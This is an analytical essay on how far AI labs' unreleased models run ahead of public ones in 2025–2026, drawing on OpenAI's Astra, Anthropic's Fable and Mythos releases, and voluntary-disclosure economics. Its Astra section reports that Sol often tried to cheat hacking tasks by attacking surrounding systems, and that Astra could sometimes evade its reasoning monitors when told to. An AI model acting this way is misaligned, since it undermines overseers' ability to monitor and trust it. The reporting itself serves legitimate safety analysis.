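Saying that a lab "cannot rule out" a capability is a lower bar than saying that the model "has" it, so the lab can take precautions before it finishes testing. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not meet new security requirements, such as isolated test environments, restricted network access and encrypted weights. Automated monitors began checking the model's written reasoning and actions wherever it used tools. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), this may have been the first time a frontier lab committed to slowing one of its own models over cyber concerns.

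Part of the slowdown came from the Hugging Face hack in July, which did not involve Astra. After the hack, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, on its latest models for two weeks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the delays to both the hack and the evidence about Astra. On 18 August, OpenAI's largest planned training run and many tasks involving Astra were still on hold. The training run restarted on 28 August. Monitoring alone added roughly 20% to the computing power needed for the work being monitored.

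OpenAI also said it would revise the framework. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* reported that most of the document dated from 2023, when many of the dangers were theoretical, and that chief executive Sam Altman had described "various degrees of misalignment" in the company's unreleased models. OpenAI still applied the old threshold to Astra. On 1 September, its *Path to Astra* (2026) concluded that the model met the Critical definition, and that its safeguards were good enough for release under the existing framework. The first finding went against OpenAI's own interest, which makes it look less suspicious that the company was rewriting a rule just as it took effect, even after Anthropic had dropped its pause commitment in February. The more serious weakness is that OpenAI itself judged both whether Astra met the definition and whether the safeguards were sufficient.

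Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks, but its training data may have described those flaws. OpenAI therefore built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws disclosed between June and August in V8, the part of Chrome that runs web pages' code. Astra scored 39.0% on this version, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 5.5%. During the test, Astra also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In separate trials run by experts, it built an attack that took over a computer when the browser opened a single file.

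The evidence on safeguards was more mixed. In a test of attempts to trick the models into helping with hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and Sol refused 59%. OpenAI also gave both models very hard hacking tasks with a tempting way to cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. Sol tried this about half the time and Astra never did. However, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) disclosed that Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than Sol's, and that Astra could sometimes evade the monitors when testers told it to. Six days after the launch, OpenAI added a clarification to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that observing no failures did not establish that the model was reliable in all settings.

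OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the first warning. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that organisations in OpenAI's Daybreak Access programme got it first, and that paying ChatGPT users and software developers would follow within days. The public version could review code for flaws and fix them, but refused to write a working attack to prove that a flaw was real. A small group of testers got the more advanced abilities, and OpenAI planned to widen access for defenders. OpenAI's August posts didn't give the original planned release date or the date staff first used Astra, so outsiders can't calculate how late the model was.

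That August, Anthropic instead argued in a 186-page report that its safeguards made a pause unnecessary. It had held back a release in April without slowing development, whereas OpenAI had now slowed both releases and development, so the labs' reputations for caution were a poor guide to their actions.

### How Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 divide access

By November Anthropic was routinely releasing one model under two names. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced on 9 November that the two were the same underlying model. Fable 5.2 has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology and is open to paying subscribers and developers. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, in most applications Opus 4.8 still answers flagged cybersecurity questions and Opus 5 answers flagged biology questions.

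Mythos 5.2 is for vetted organisations. Security teams apply through the Cyber Verification Program, and biomedical researchers through a similar programme for life sciences. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* explains that the cyber programme once covered only the less capable Opus and Sonnet models. In October Anthropic divided the programme into three levels of access and moved the Project Glasswing members into one of them. Organisations can therefore apply for the full model, whereas in April most of the launch partners were large companies that Anthropic had brought together. Both versions cost the same.

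The published scores show where Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 differ, but not by how much. On a test of scientific work, Fable scored 74.6% and Mythos scored 75.3%. For hacking and protein design, Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* gives only the Mythos scores, such as 76.3% on a test of cyberattack scenarios. Opus 5.5, a cheaper model, is the closest comparison, and it scored 67.6% on that test with its safeguards off. For such tasks, the public gets answers from the older Opus 4.8, so the real difference is probably more than nine points.

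### Results from models the public could not use

The other evidence about unreleased models in 2026 came mostly from mathematical proofs.

In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős about unit distances. In 1946 Erdős had asked how many pairs among n points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. He conjectured that the number grows only very slightly faster than n. The model found an infinite family of arrangements in which it grows faster than that by a fixed power of n. According to eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem*, outside mathematicians checked the proof. This mattered because critics had recently accused OpenAI of overstating GPT-5's part in solving other Erdős problems. BeInCrypto's *OpenAI Model Autonomously Cracks 80-Year Math Problem, Shifting AI Research Stakes* describes the model as general-purpose.

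Around 1 August, OpenAI published solutions to ten problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science on which nobody had made progress for at least a decade. It credited "an internal version of Astra". The Decoder noted in *OpenAI announces its "next major model" Astra* that this was the first official use of the name.

*Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP...* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, October 2026) refuted two assumptions that computer scientists had relied on for years. An internal Anthropic model produced the proof, and Alman and Vassilevska Williams simplified and strengthened it. The first assumption concerned 3SUM, the problem of deciding whether any three numbers in a list of n add up to zero. The second concerned APSP, the problem of finding the shortest route between every pair of points in a network. Simple methods take about n² steps for 3SUM and n³ for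 APSP, and researchers had assumed that nobody could reduce those exponents. The new methods reduce them to 1.9992 and 2.9995. Even for a list of a million numbers, the 3SUM method saves only about 1% of the steps, so the result matters for theory, not practical computing.

The startup Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture in early November. The theorem implies that, on most random inputs, a quantum computer cannot answer a yes-or-no question with exponentially fewer looks at the data than an ordinary computer needs. The startup's research system ran on a non-public Anthropic model and found the proof on the third day, The Quantum Insider reported in *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (2026). At least one company outside Anthropic was therefore using the model while it was unavailable to the public.

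All these results are genuine, and they show that unreleased models can do research that experts had failed at for decades. They are much weaker evidence of how far ahead those models are, partly because labs choose what to publish. OpenAI said it spent less than $2,000 on each of the ten problems, but Willison (2026) pointed out that it did not say how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without a solution. The announcement would look the same whether Astra had solved all ten problems it tried or ten out of 500 (2%), which would have cost about $1 million in total, an amount OpenAI could easily afford.

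A striking result may also come more from effort than from a better model. In July Anthropic announced that Mythos Preview had found weaknesses in cryptographic systems. The work took $100,000 worth of tokens and repeated instructions to look for hard findings instead of easy ones. Mythos Preview was five months old by then, and Fable 5 was about as capable apart from its filters. Few outsiders would have spent that much on one attempt, even with the same model.

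Success at one kind of task also doesn't measure general ability. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, published when the model launched, reported a score of 97.6% on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a test of research mathematics, against 87.8% for Anthropic's public Claude Fable 5.1. But on Humanity's Last Exam, which covers many academic subjects, Astra scored 57.2% and Fable 5.1 scored 65.0%. Someone who had judged Astra by its ten proofs in August would have wrongly expected it to lead on both tests.

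An unreleased model may also be an early version of the lab's next product. That was true of Astra, which went on sale about a month after the ten proofs. It may also be true of the Anthropic model behind the 3SUM proof, because Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 came out five weeks after that paper. But in 2025 OpenAI said that its mathematics olympiad model belonged to a separate internal research track and that the forthcoming GPT-5 would lack the same mathematical ability, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5 to launch soon as OpenAI showcases major AI milestone*.

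### Estimating the gap

Few dates are known. In this table, "by" means internal use began on or before the date given, and a blank means the date is unknown.

| Model | First known internal use | Announcement | Public release |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's olympiad model | By summer 2025 | Summer 2025 | |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 24 February 2026 | 7 April 2026 | None (partners only) |
| OpenAI's unit distance model | By May 2026 | May 2026 | |
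| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | | 9 June 2026 | 9 June 2026 (Fable 5 only) |
| GPT-6 Astra | By 1 August 2026 | By 1 August 2026 | From 3 September 2026 |
| Anthropic's 3SUM model | By 5 October 2026 | October 2026 | |
| Anthropic's Aaronson-Ambainis model | By early November 2026 | November 2026 | |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | | 9 November 2026 | 9 November 2026 (Fable 5.2 only) |

Mythos Preview is the only model with an exact starting date. If Fable 5 counts as its public equivalent, the gap was about three and a half months. The gap for Astra was at least a month and probably longer, because the model is unlikely to have solved ten famous problems on its first day.

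*Beware delaying public deployment*, a mid-2026 essay arguing mainly that such delays may do more harm than good, also counts from the first internal use. It put the gap for Mythos at "4 months and counting", because it didn't count partner access or Fable 5, which was then under export controls, as a public release of Mythos. The guess of three to six months in the forum post on access for outside researchers is in the same range. This agreement gives the estimates only limited support, because they all rely on a few cases from the same months. Anthropic published the starting date for Mythos Preview because it considered the model exceptional. Ordinary models may reach the public faster, and models that labs never mention aren't counted.

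Another measure of a lab's lead is how long a withheld ability stays rare. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months. OpenAI announced Astra, its first Critical model, two to three months later. The two companies rate models on different scales, so Astra and Mythos may not be equally good at hacking, but Anthropic seems more likely to have overestimated the time than underestimated it.

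The capability gap is easier to estimate for Astra because OpenAI published its own figures for both Astra and the model the public was using in August.

| Test | What it covers | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench Science | Scientific work on a computer | 22.4% | 64.6% |
| ExploitBench, June–August flaws | Turning recent flaws into attacks | 5.5% | 39.0% |
| AutomationBench | Business tasks | 18.1% | 41.4% |
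| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Research mathematics | 83.0% | 97.6% |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Operating a computer | 65.7% | 72.6% |
| DeepSWE | Software engineering | 72.7% | 74.1% |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | A combined score from many tests | 60.9 | 61.2 |

A scientist or a hacker would have noticed an enormous difference between the two models, but a programmer might have noticed very little, and the combined index was nearly the same for both. Because the gap depends on the kind of work, any number given for it has to specify which kind. The table may overstate the gap in early August, since it uses the version that OpenAI launched in September, after more training and testing.

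The public could also buy models from other labs. When OpenAI's closely guarded Astra came out, a competitor was already selling Fable 5.1, which scored 65.7 on the combined index, 4.5 points above Astra. Astra was well ahead, however, in mathematics and in exploiting software flaws.

The gap between the models a lab can use and those the public can use depends on what the lab delays. Anthropic widened the gap in April by withholding a finished model that its staff kept using. Its November decision to postpone training the next model should narrow it, because the public can already use Fable 5.2 and the company has to wait for its successor.

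## Do outsiders read a cautious release as a lack of progress?

People outside the labs mostly know the public models, so a lab that keeps its best work back may look less capable than it is. Someone who wants labs to release quickly can build an argument on this:

1. Outsiders judge a lab's progress by the models they can use.
2. A cautious lab gives them less to use.
3. They therefore underrate the lab.
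4. The lab loses customers, staff and standing, and policymakers prepare for weaker AI than the labs already have.

OpenAI's Sam Altman told Congress in May 2023 that the company had released GPT-4 because people and institutions "need time to update and adjust to increasingly capable AI". He said first-hand experience had improved the discussion. Transformer's *GPT-5’s botched launch has serious consequences* likewise suggests that the debate about regulation would look very different if the public had never seen GPT-4 and its successors.

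The public mostly judges by what it can use, and so do some people who follow AI closely. In August 2025 one prediction market, Accrue's *Which company has best AI model end of August?*, paid out on whichever company topped Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard based on users' votes. A lab with a far better unreleased model could have lost. The bettors may have known this, but they only had to predict the leaderboard.

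The argument is weaker when a lab discloses the model it is holding back. OpenAI announced its olympiad model, and Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, without offering either to the public, so outsiders still had some evidence of progress. The argument applies in full only when a lab holds back a model and says nothing about it.

### What outsiders can infer from silence

Suppose outsiders think a lab is equally likely to be ahead of its rivals or stuck. The lab then releases and announces nothing for six months. Labs that are ahead have a 30% chance of such a quiet half-year, and labs that are stuck have a 60% chance. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives

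P(ahead | quiet) = (0.5 × 0.3) / (0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.15 / 0.45 = 1/3

In a hypothetical group of 200 labs, 100 are ahead and 100 are stuck. In any half-year, 30 of the labs that are ahead and 60 of the stuck labs go quiet. The chance that a quiet lab is ahead is therefore 30 in 90, or one in three, compared with one in two for all the labs.

The result depends on how often labs that are ahead go quiet. If they also go quiet 60% of the time, perhaps because they are testing safeguards or using their best models for research, then 60 of 120 quiet labs are ahead and outsiders learn nothing from the silence. If they go quiet 80% of the time, then 80 of 140 quiet labs, or 57%, are ahead, and silence is a mildly good sign.

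Outsiders who lower their estimate to one in three are right to do so if the 30% is correct. They underrate the quiet labs that are ahead and overrate the quiet labs that are stuck, but these errors cancel out on average. Caution misleads outsiders most when it is new, because they haven't noticed that labs have changed their habits. If leading labs now go quiet 60% of the time and outsiders still assume 30%, they will put the chance that a quiet lab is ahead at one in three when it should be one in two.

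### Google, LaMDA and ChatGPT

Google is the best-known example of a company whose caution seemed to put it behind. Two of its researchers, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, built a chatbot called Meena, which Shazeer predicted could replace Google's search engine and earn trillions of dollars. Executives refused to release it because of concerns about safety and fairness. The two men left in 2021 and founded the chatbot company Character.AI, according to International Business Times' *Google Spends $2.7 Billion To Rehire Star AI Engineer*. NBC Chicago reported that both later rejoined Google with some of their research team.

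Shazeer and De Freitas's departure from Google shows that a lab can lose valuable staff by refusing to release their work. But it isn't evidence of what outsiders believe about a cautious lab. The two had built some of Google's technology themselves, and they left because they wanted people to use it.

Google was also careful with LaMDA, a later chatbot that became famous in 2022 when an engineer, Blake Lemoine, said it was sentient. That August the company let the public try it in an app, but only through structured scenarios. OpenAI launched ChatGPT at the end of November and let people ask whatever they liked. About a week later, Google employees asked at a company meeting whether Google had missed its chance. Chief executive Sundar Pichai and AI head Jeff Dean answered that Google had to move "conservatively" because of its size and the "reputational risk", according to The Independent's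 *Google is not releasing its AI bot competitor to ChatGPT*. Gizmodo's *Why Google Isn’t Rushing Forward With AI Chatbots* explained that they worried a chatbot's mistakes would make people trust Google's other products less.

Google also had a commercial reason to wait. It earns money when people click on advertisements beside search results, and those are awkward to fit into a conversation. TheWrap's *Why Google Ceded the Race to Debuting a Superior Chatbot* made this point in December 2022. It also called LaMDA more capable than ChatGPT and quoted Lemoine's prediction that LaMDA would "smoke" its rival. So at least some outsiders thought Google was losing despite having the better technology, and didn't infer from the missing product that it had nothing to release.

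The stock market's reaction is also hard to interpret. ChatGPT's success reportedly set off a "code red" at Google, and on 6 February 2023 the company announced a test launch of Bard, a chatbot powered by LaMDA (Fortune, 2023). Two days later Google's parent company, Alphabet, lost $100 billion in market value. *Alphabet shares dive after Google AI chatbot Bard flubs answer in ad* attributes the fall to an error in a promotional video and a disappointing company event, which fed worries that Google was losing ground to Microsoft, OpenAI's main backer. Before that day the shares had risen 15% since the start of the year, even though Google had no public chatbot for most of that time. Other things also move share prices, but the sudden loss followed a bad launch, and investors had tolerated the lack of a public chatbot before it.

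Google also probably had no finished product to hold back. In April 2026 Pichai said that the company had chosen not to release its chatbot first because the internal version still gave answers that could be dangerous or inconsistent. He said it had not had enough reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the lab trains the model to produce the kind they prefer. Free Press Journal's *Google Created ChatGPT-Like Tech First But Held Back, Says Sundar Pichai* (2026) presents this as a defence of Google. But OpenAI had used that kind of training to make ChatGPT pleasant and fairly reliable, so people who thought Google was behind at making a chatbot fit for the public were probably right, even if its underlying model was as good.

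Google looked slow because anyone could try a rival's product, ChatGPT. Before it came out, few people outside the industry had reason to ask why Google had not released a chatbot.

### How people read GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, after Altman promoted it with a picture of the Death Star from *Star Wars*. A new "router", meant to send each question to a suitable model, malfunctioned. OpenAI also removed older models that people liked, then restored one after complaints. Al-Sibai's *GPT-5 Is Turning Into a Disaster* quotes the academic Ethan Mollick, who wrote that a user might get the best available AI or one of the worst and could not tell which. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* describes the apologies and retreat that followed.

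Many commentators treated GPT-5's launch as news about AI in general. According to Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt*, *New Scientist* wrote that the model's modest gains suggested progress was slowing, and the *Financial Times* asked whether AI was "hitting a wall". In *GPT-5*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called the model "overdue, overhyped and underwhelming". *OpenAI's ChatGPT-5 Rollout Disaster Ruined My Faith in AGI*, a Bloomberg Government commentary for policy readers, took users' demands for the old models as a sign that the technology had plateaued. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means roughly AI that can do most human work.) One user whom Al-Sibai quoted was now "a lot less concerned" about superintelligence.

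GPT-5 was a disappointing product, but not a cautious release. OpenAI did not withhold it from anyone for safety reasons, and publicly called it a major step. The step was small mainly because OpenAI had not used much more computing power on it. An OpenAI researcher quoted in Transformer's *GPT-5 is no slowdown* said that GPT-3 and GPT-4 each used about 100 times as much computing power in pretraining as the model before, and that GPT-5 did not. The article also says that its writer was too hasty in earlier calling the release "surprisingly incremental". Altman said that OpenAI could have made another giant model, but it was short of chips and would have disappointed the many people who wanted to use it, so it tried to make a model that was cheap to run.

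Users could reasonably dislike GPT-5, but it was a mistake to assume that it was the best OpenAI could do. Weeks before the release, the company had announced its olympiad model and warned that GPT-5 would not match it in mathematics. Anyone could have concluded from this that OpenAI's research was ahead of its product, yet the headlines were about the product. This is better evidence than the LaMDA case that outsiders judge a lab's progress by the models they can use.

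Bayes' rule helps explain why a weak product can damage a lab's reputation more than silence. Suppose people assume that labs release their best models, so they expect a lab that is ahead to launch a weak flagship only 5% of the time and a stuck lab to do so 50% of the time. One weak launch then lowers their estimate of the chance that the lab is ahead from one in two to one in 11. If labs that are ahead actually launch modest, cheap models 25% of the time, the estimate should fall only to one in three.

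People with access to a model can misjudge progress too. Mowshowitz points out in *GPT-5* that a cleverer model often adds little on simple questions, because the older one already gave a good answer. He also cites Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher, who argues that how fast progress appears depends on which models people compare. Someone who watches only fast, free models sees slower progress than someone who watches expensive models that reason at length, and the most expensive internal models would show the fastest progress of all. Comparisons with the past were also unfair because commentators compared GPT-5 with rival models a few months old, but remembered GPT-4 as a leap from much older technology.

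### Did officials think AI had stalled?

Two days after GPT-5's launch, David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, posted that the "Doomer narratives were wrong". He wrote that leading models were clustering around similar scores and kept overtaking one another, which shouldn't happen if one company's AI was rapidly improving itself. The publication Transformer raised the concern that GPT-5 would give people like Sacks "a false sense of security".

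Sacks denied that any company was running away with the lead, but he still saw strong improvement in AI. "None of this is to gainsay the progress," he wrote in the same post, which Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025) reprinted. Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025) also records his warning that the race "could change". His evidence can't rule out a hidden lead, because scores for released models can cluster even if one lab has something much better in-house.

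There is little evidence that GPT-5 changed policy. In one telling anecdote, Mowshowitz quotes Dave Kasten, who works on AI policy, as saying that many people in Washington who barely used AI had asked him what would happen "now that GPT-5 is a failure". The mood alarmed Mowshowitz, but he conceded that the administration had chosen its main policies months earlier, including its emphasis on selling American chips abroad. The launch gave officials another argument for those policies.

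People with money at stake reacted less than the commentators did. Investors in other AI companies "largely shrugged off the stumble", according to The Week's *GPT-5*, and Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI's usage rose after the launch. We can't infer from this what investors and customers thought about the pace of research. Customers will use a good, cheap model whether or not they believe its maker is close to AGI.

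### What forecasters made of it

Some forecasters lowered their expectations after GPT-5, even though they had better evidence than the headlines. METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. GPT-5 was right on the existing trend. In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt calculated that time horizons had doubled about every 135 days in 2025, against about 210 days historically. He still cut his probability that AI would fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 from about 25% to about 15%, because at the start of the year he had thought progress might be much faster.

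In April 2026, he wrote in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* that the probability for the same date was a bit below 30%. His estimate after GPT-5 now looks too low, though it may have been reasonable in August 2025.

Secrecy can explain only part of such a swing. Greenblatt dated models by their public release, so his trend would miss models the labs had not released. He expected time horizons to double about every 170 days over the next two years. At that rate, an internal model four months ahead of the public one could handle tasks about 1.6 times as long (2 to the power of 120/170). That lead matters to a rival, but a steady four-month lag would put a forecast off by only about four months. The error would be large only if the lag grew, or if progress inside the labs sped up before the public saw the results.

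AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, also changed its forecast. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. The group defines this as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software. Three months earlier, the group had been correcting newspapers that, in its view, misreported how its forecasts had changed. Its *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists the headlines, including one announcing that a leading expert had delayed his timeline for the possible destruction of humanity.

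By September 2026, talk of AI progress stalling had given way to talk of AGI. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), OpenAI's leaders and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, spoke openly of AGI's arrival around the release of GPT-6 Astra, which people called a "generational leap". The model came out 13 months after GPT-5.

### After Mythos Preview

When Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview in April 2026, critics complained that the company was getting too much credit, and few took the decision as a sign of weakness. Marcus, in *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, called the routine "scare, hype, release" and noted that some of the people behind OpenAI's GPT-2 announcement had since moved to Anthropic. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* also compared the two cases, but conceded that Anthropic's caution might be justified.

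*Are frontier models really too dangerous?*, the blog post that called the government's limits good marketing, included the mock advertisement "Get the tech that's too dangerous to be released!" These observers had come to see a restricted launch as a sign that a company had a frontier model, or at least wanted people to think it had one. The sample is small, however, and consists of writers who follow AI for a living.

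Two differences probably explain why outsiders did not read Anthropic's caution as a lack of progress, as they had Google's. Anthropic announced its model and published flaws that other people could check, so outsiders did not have to guess what it had. And no rival was then selling an equivalent that millions of people could try. If OpenAI had released a model as good at hacking for general sale that week, Anthropic's restraint might have looked much more like Google's.

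US officials did not act as if Anthropic had stalled. About two months after the announcement, the government used export controls against Anthropic's next models. Officials may have been responding more to the abilities of those models than to anything Anthropic withheld in April, but their action was the opposite of the complacency the argument predicts.

Anthropic's share price rose steeply that spring. The company was still private, so people could buy shares only from employees and earlier investors, on the secondary market. These sales implied a value of about $1 trillion by 23 April, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic reportedly hits $1 trillion implied valuation on secondary markets* (2026). In February investors had valued the company at $380 billion. OpenAI, long the more valuable of the two, was trading at about $880 billion.

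One dealer said a price of $960 billion would have been "unthinkable" a month earlier, and Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview during that month. But the dealers and investors attributed the price to the company's revenue and the shortage of shares for sale. Annualised revenue had grown from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $30 billion by March, before the announcement. Pulse 2.0's *Anthropic* (2026) says Project Glasswing drew attention to the company, and also names revenue as a key driver. By July the implied value was $1.2 trillion, though Quartz (2026) noted that few trades went through because hardly anyone would sell. Withholding its best model clearly did not ruin Anthropic's standing with investors, but these prices can't show whether it helped, because nobody knows what they would have been without Mythos Preview.

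There is even less evidence about the general public. Nobody seems to have polled people on how advanced they thought a lab was both before and after it withheld a model. There is also no good count of customers who left a lab because they took its caution for failure. Claims about what "the public" concluded from LaMDA, GPT-5 or Mythos Preview rest mostly on headlines and posts by people who already had strong views about AI.

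Forecasters have adapted more visibly. By mid-2026 the AI Futures Project was using Anthropic's surveys of its own staff to estimate how much AI sped up coding, and was adjusting for Mythos Preview. This shortens the delay from waiting for public models but makes forecasts depend on figures the lab collects about itself. Greenblatt was unconvinced by one such figure. He wrote in the title of a post, listed in 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, that he would bring his forecasts sharply forward if Mythos had really made Anthropic's staff four times as productive.

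## When does a lab gain by revealing a model it has not released?

The Bayes' rule example took as given how often strong and weak labs go quiet. But labs choose whether to speak, and they consider how outsiders will interpret their silence. Economists and accounting researchers have studied this choice, which they call voluntary disclosure, since about 1980. Their work is mostly about companies with news for customers or investors, but much of the reasoning also applies to a lab with an unreleased model.

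In the simplest version, a lab can tell the truth or say nothing, but it can't lie. It gains by revealing its model if

x − c > s

where x is what outsiders would think the lab was worth if they knew the model's capability, c is the cost of revealing it, and s is what they think a silent lab is worth. The difficulty is that s depends on which labs stay silent, and labs decide whether to stay silent by looking at s.

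In an example with invented numbers, labs' capabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and outsiders value each lab at their best estimate of its capability. They therefore value a lab they know nothing about at 50.

### If revealing is free

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) describes a seller with a closed box of apples. Buyers know that the box holds between 0 and 100 apples and that the seller has counted them. If the seller truthfully says there are at least six, buyers should conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said "at least seven". If the seller says nothing, buyers should assume that the box is empty.

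The same thing, which economists call unravelling, happens to the labs. If they all stay silent, each is valued at the average of 50, so every lab above 50 gains by revealing its capability. The average of the remaining labs is then 25, so those between 25 and 50 gain by revealing theirs. That lowers the average of the rest to 12.5, and so on until only a lab with a capability of 0 has no reason to reveal it.

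*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) reached the same result for a salesman who can hide facts about a product but can't misstate them. The buyer does best to adopt "extreme skepticism" and assume that anything the salesman leaves out is bad. The salesman then does best to tell the buyer everything.

Neither result depends on competition or on the seller having a reputation to protect. Grossman's seller is a monopolist who will never meet the buyer again. If Grossman is right, a law requiring disclosure adds nothing to a law against lying. But the argument requires that buyers can check what the seller tells them, that disclosure costs nothing, and that buyers know the seller has something to disclose. AI labs don't reveal everything, and all three conditions can fail for them.

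### If revealing has a cost

In 1983 the accounting researcher Robert Verrecchia added a cost of disclosure. Suppose that revealing a model costs a lab 10 points, whatever the model's capability. Labs below some threshold T now stay silent. Their average capability is T/2, so that is what outsiders think a silent lab is worth. A lab exactly at the threshold does equally well either way:

T − 10 = T/2, so T = 20

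Labs worth less than 20 stay silent and are valued at 10. A lab worth 60 reveals its model and ends up with 50. A lab worth 15 would end up with only 5 if it revealed its model, so it prefers to stay silent and be valued at 10.

The threshold in this example is always twice the cost, until the cost reaches 50 and every lab stays silent. Zhu, in *Verrecchia (1983)*, suggests that the cost may fall over time, which would help explain why companies release some results late. A lab at 15 would disclose once the cost fell below 7.5, for example because rivals had found the same technique. Richarson (2001), in *Discretionary Disclosure*, reports Verrecchia's later finding that the threshold also falls as the information becomes more precise, because withholding precise information hurts a firm more. Better tests of AI models should therefore increase the harm a lab suffers from withholding results.

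Revealing models makes labs worse off on average. Outsiders' estimates are right on average whether or not labs reveal anything, so the average lab is worth 50 before any loss from revealing. But four labs in five lose 10 points by revealing their models, which lowers the average to 42. Smith points out in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8* that a firm would prefer to commit in advance never to disclose. Labs could in principle agree not to reveal unreleased models, but a lab worth 90 would gain 30 points by breaking the agreement.

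### If outsiders don't know whether a lab has anything to reveal

Milgrom assumed that the buyer can tell when the salesman is holding something back. He recognised that this was an extreme assumption and left the alternative for others to explore. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers keep quiet about news that would move the share price without harming future earnings. As Smith explains it, Dye's answer was that investors can't distinguish a manager who is hiding bad news from one who has no news.

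Suppose that revealing is free again, but a quarter of the labs haven't finished testing their models and so have nothing to show. Outsiders can't tell which labs these are. Of 120 labs, 30 are untested, with an average capability of 50. The other 90 reveal their models if they are above a threshold T. The threshold has to equal the average capability of all the silent labs:

T = (30 × 50 + 0.9T × T/2) / (30 + 0.9T)

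The solution is T = 33⅓. Thirty tested labs fall below that level, with an average of about 17. They stay silent, so outsiders can't distinguish them from the 30 untested labs. Together, the 60 silent labs average 33⅓.

Smith shows that the threshold in this kind of disclosure model is always below the overall average. Doubt about whether labs have anything to reveal can therefore protect a weak lab, but it never gives a strong lab a reason to hide.

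Outsiders can sometimes work out afterwards that a company was hiding something. According to *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers* (Kwon, 1988), one sign is that investors learn bad news independently and managers then reveal that things are less bad than feared. Similarly, a lab that answered talk of a slowdown by presenting a result from months earlier would show that it had been holding that result back.

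### Why the strongest labs might stay silent

In the earlier case, revealing a model lowers a lab's payoff by 10, and every lab has something to reveal. If the government also blocks any model whose revealed capability is above 80, revealing such a model is worth 0. Every lab with a model above 80 then stays silent, because silence is worth more than 0.

Imagine 100 labs. The T labs below the threshold average T/2, and the 20 labs above 80 average 90. Outsiders can't distinguish the two groups, so they value each silent lab at

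s = (T × T/2 + 20 × 90) / (T + 20)

A lab at the threshold must again do equally well either way, so s = T − 10. Putting the two together gives

(T − 10)(T + 20) = T²/2 + 1,800

T² + 20T − 4,000 = 0

T = −10 + √4,100 ≈ 54

Labs worth less than about 54 or more than 80 stay silent, and outsiders value each of them at about 44. The labs in between, about a quarter of the total, reveal something. The table shows what four labs end up with after costs.

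| Capability | Revealing is free | Revealing costs 10 | Revealing costs 10, and models above 80 are blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 (reveals) | 10 (silent) | 44 (silent) |
| 30 | 30 (reveals) | 20 (reveals) | 44 (silent) |
| 60 | 60 (reveals) | 50 (reveals) | 50 (reveals) |
| 90 | 90 (reveals) | 80 (reveals) | 44 (silent) |

Both the weakest and the strongest labs now stay silent. Because the labs above 80 are silent, outsiders rate every silent lab more highly, so a lab at 30 stops revealing its model even though nobody would block it. Outsiders overvalue the weaker silent labs by 17 points on average and undervalue the strongest by 46, but the errors cancel out because there are more weak labs. An investor who holds shares in all the labs therefore loses nothing, but anyone trying to find the most dangerous model learns very little from which labs are silent.

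The example has the same structure as a model in *Costly Disclosures in a Voluntary Disclosure Model with an Opponent* (Suijs, 1999). Suijs combines Verrecchia's fixed cost of disclosure with Alfred Wagenhofer's idea that an opponent, such as a competitor, will harm a firm it thinks is worth more than a certain amount. The harm is limited, so firms with outstanding news may reveal it and accept the harm, while firms with merely good news withhold it.

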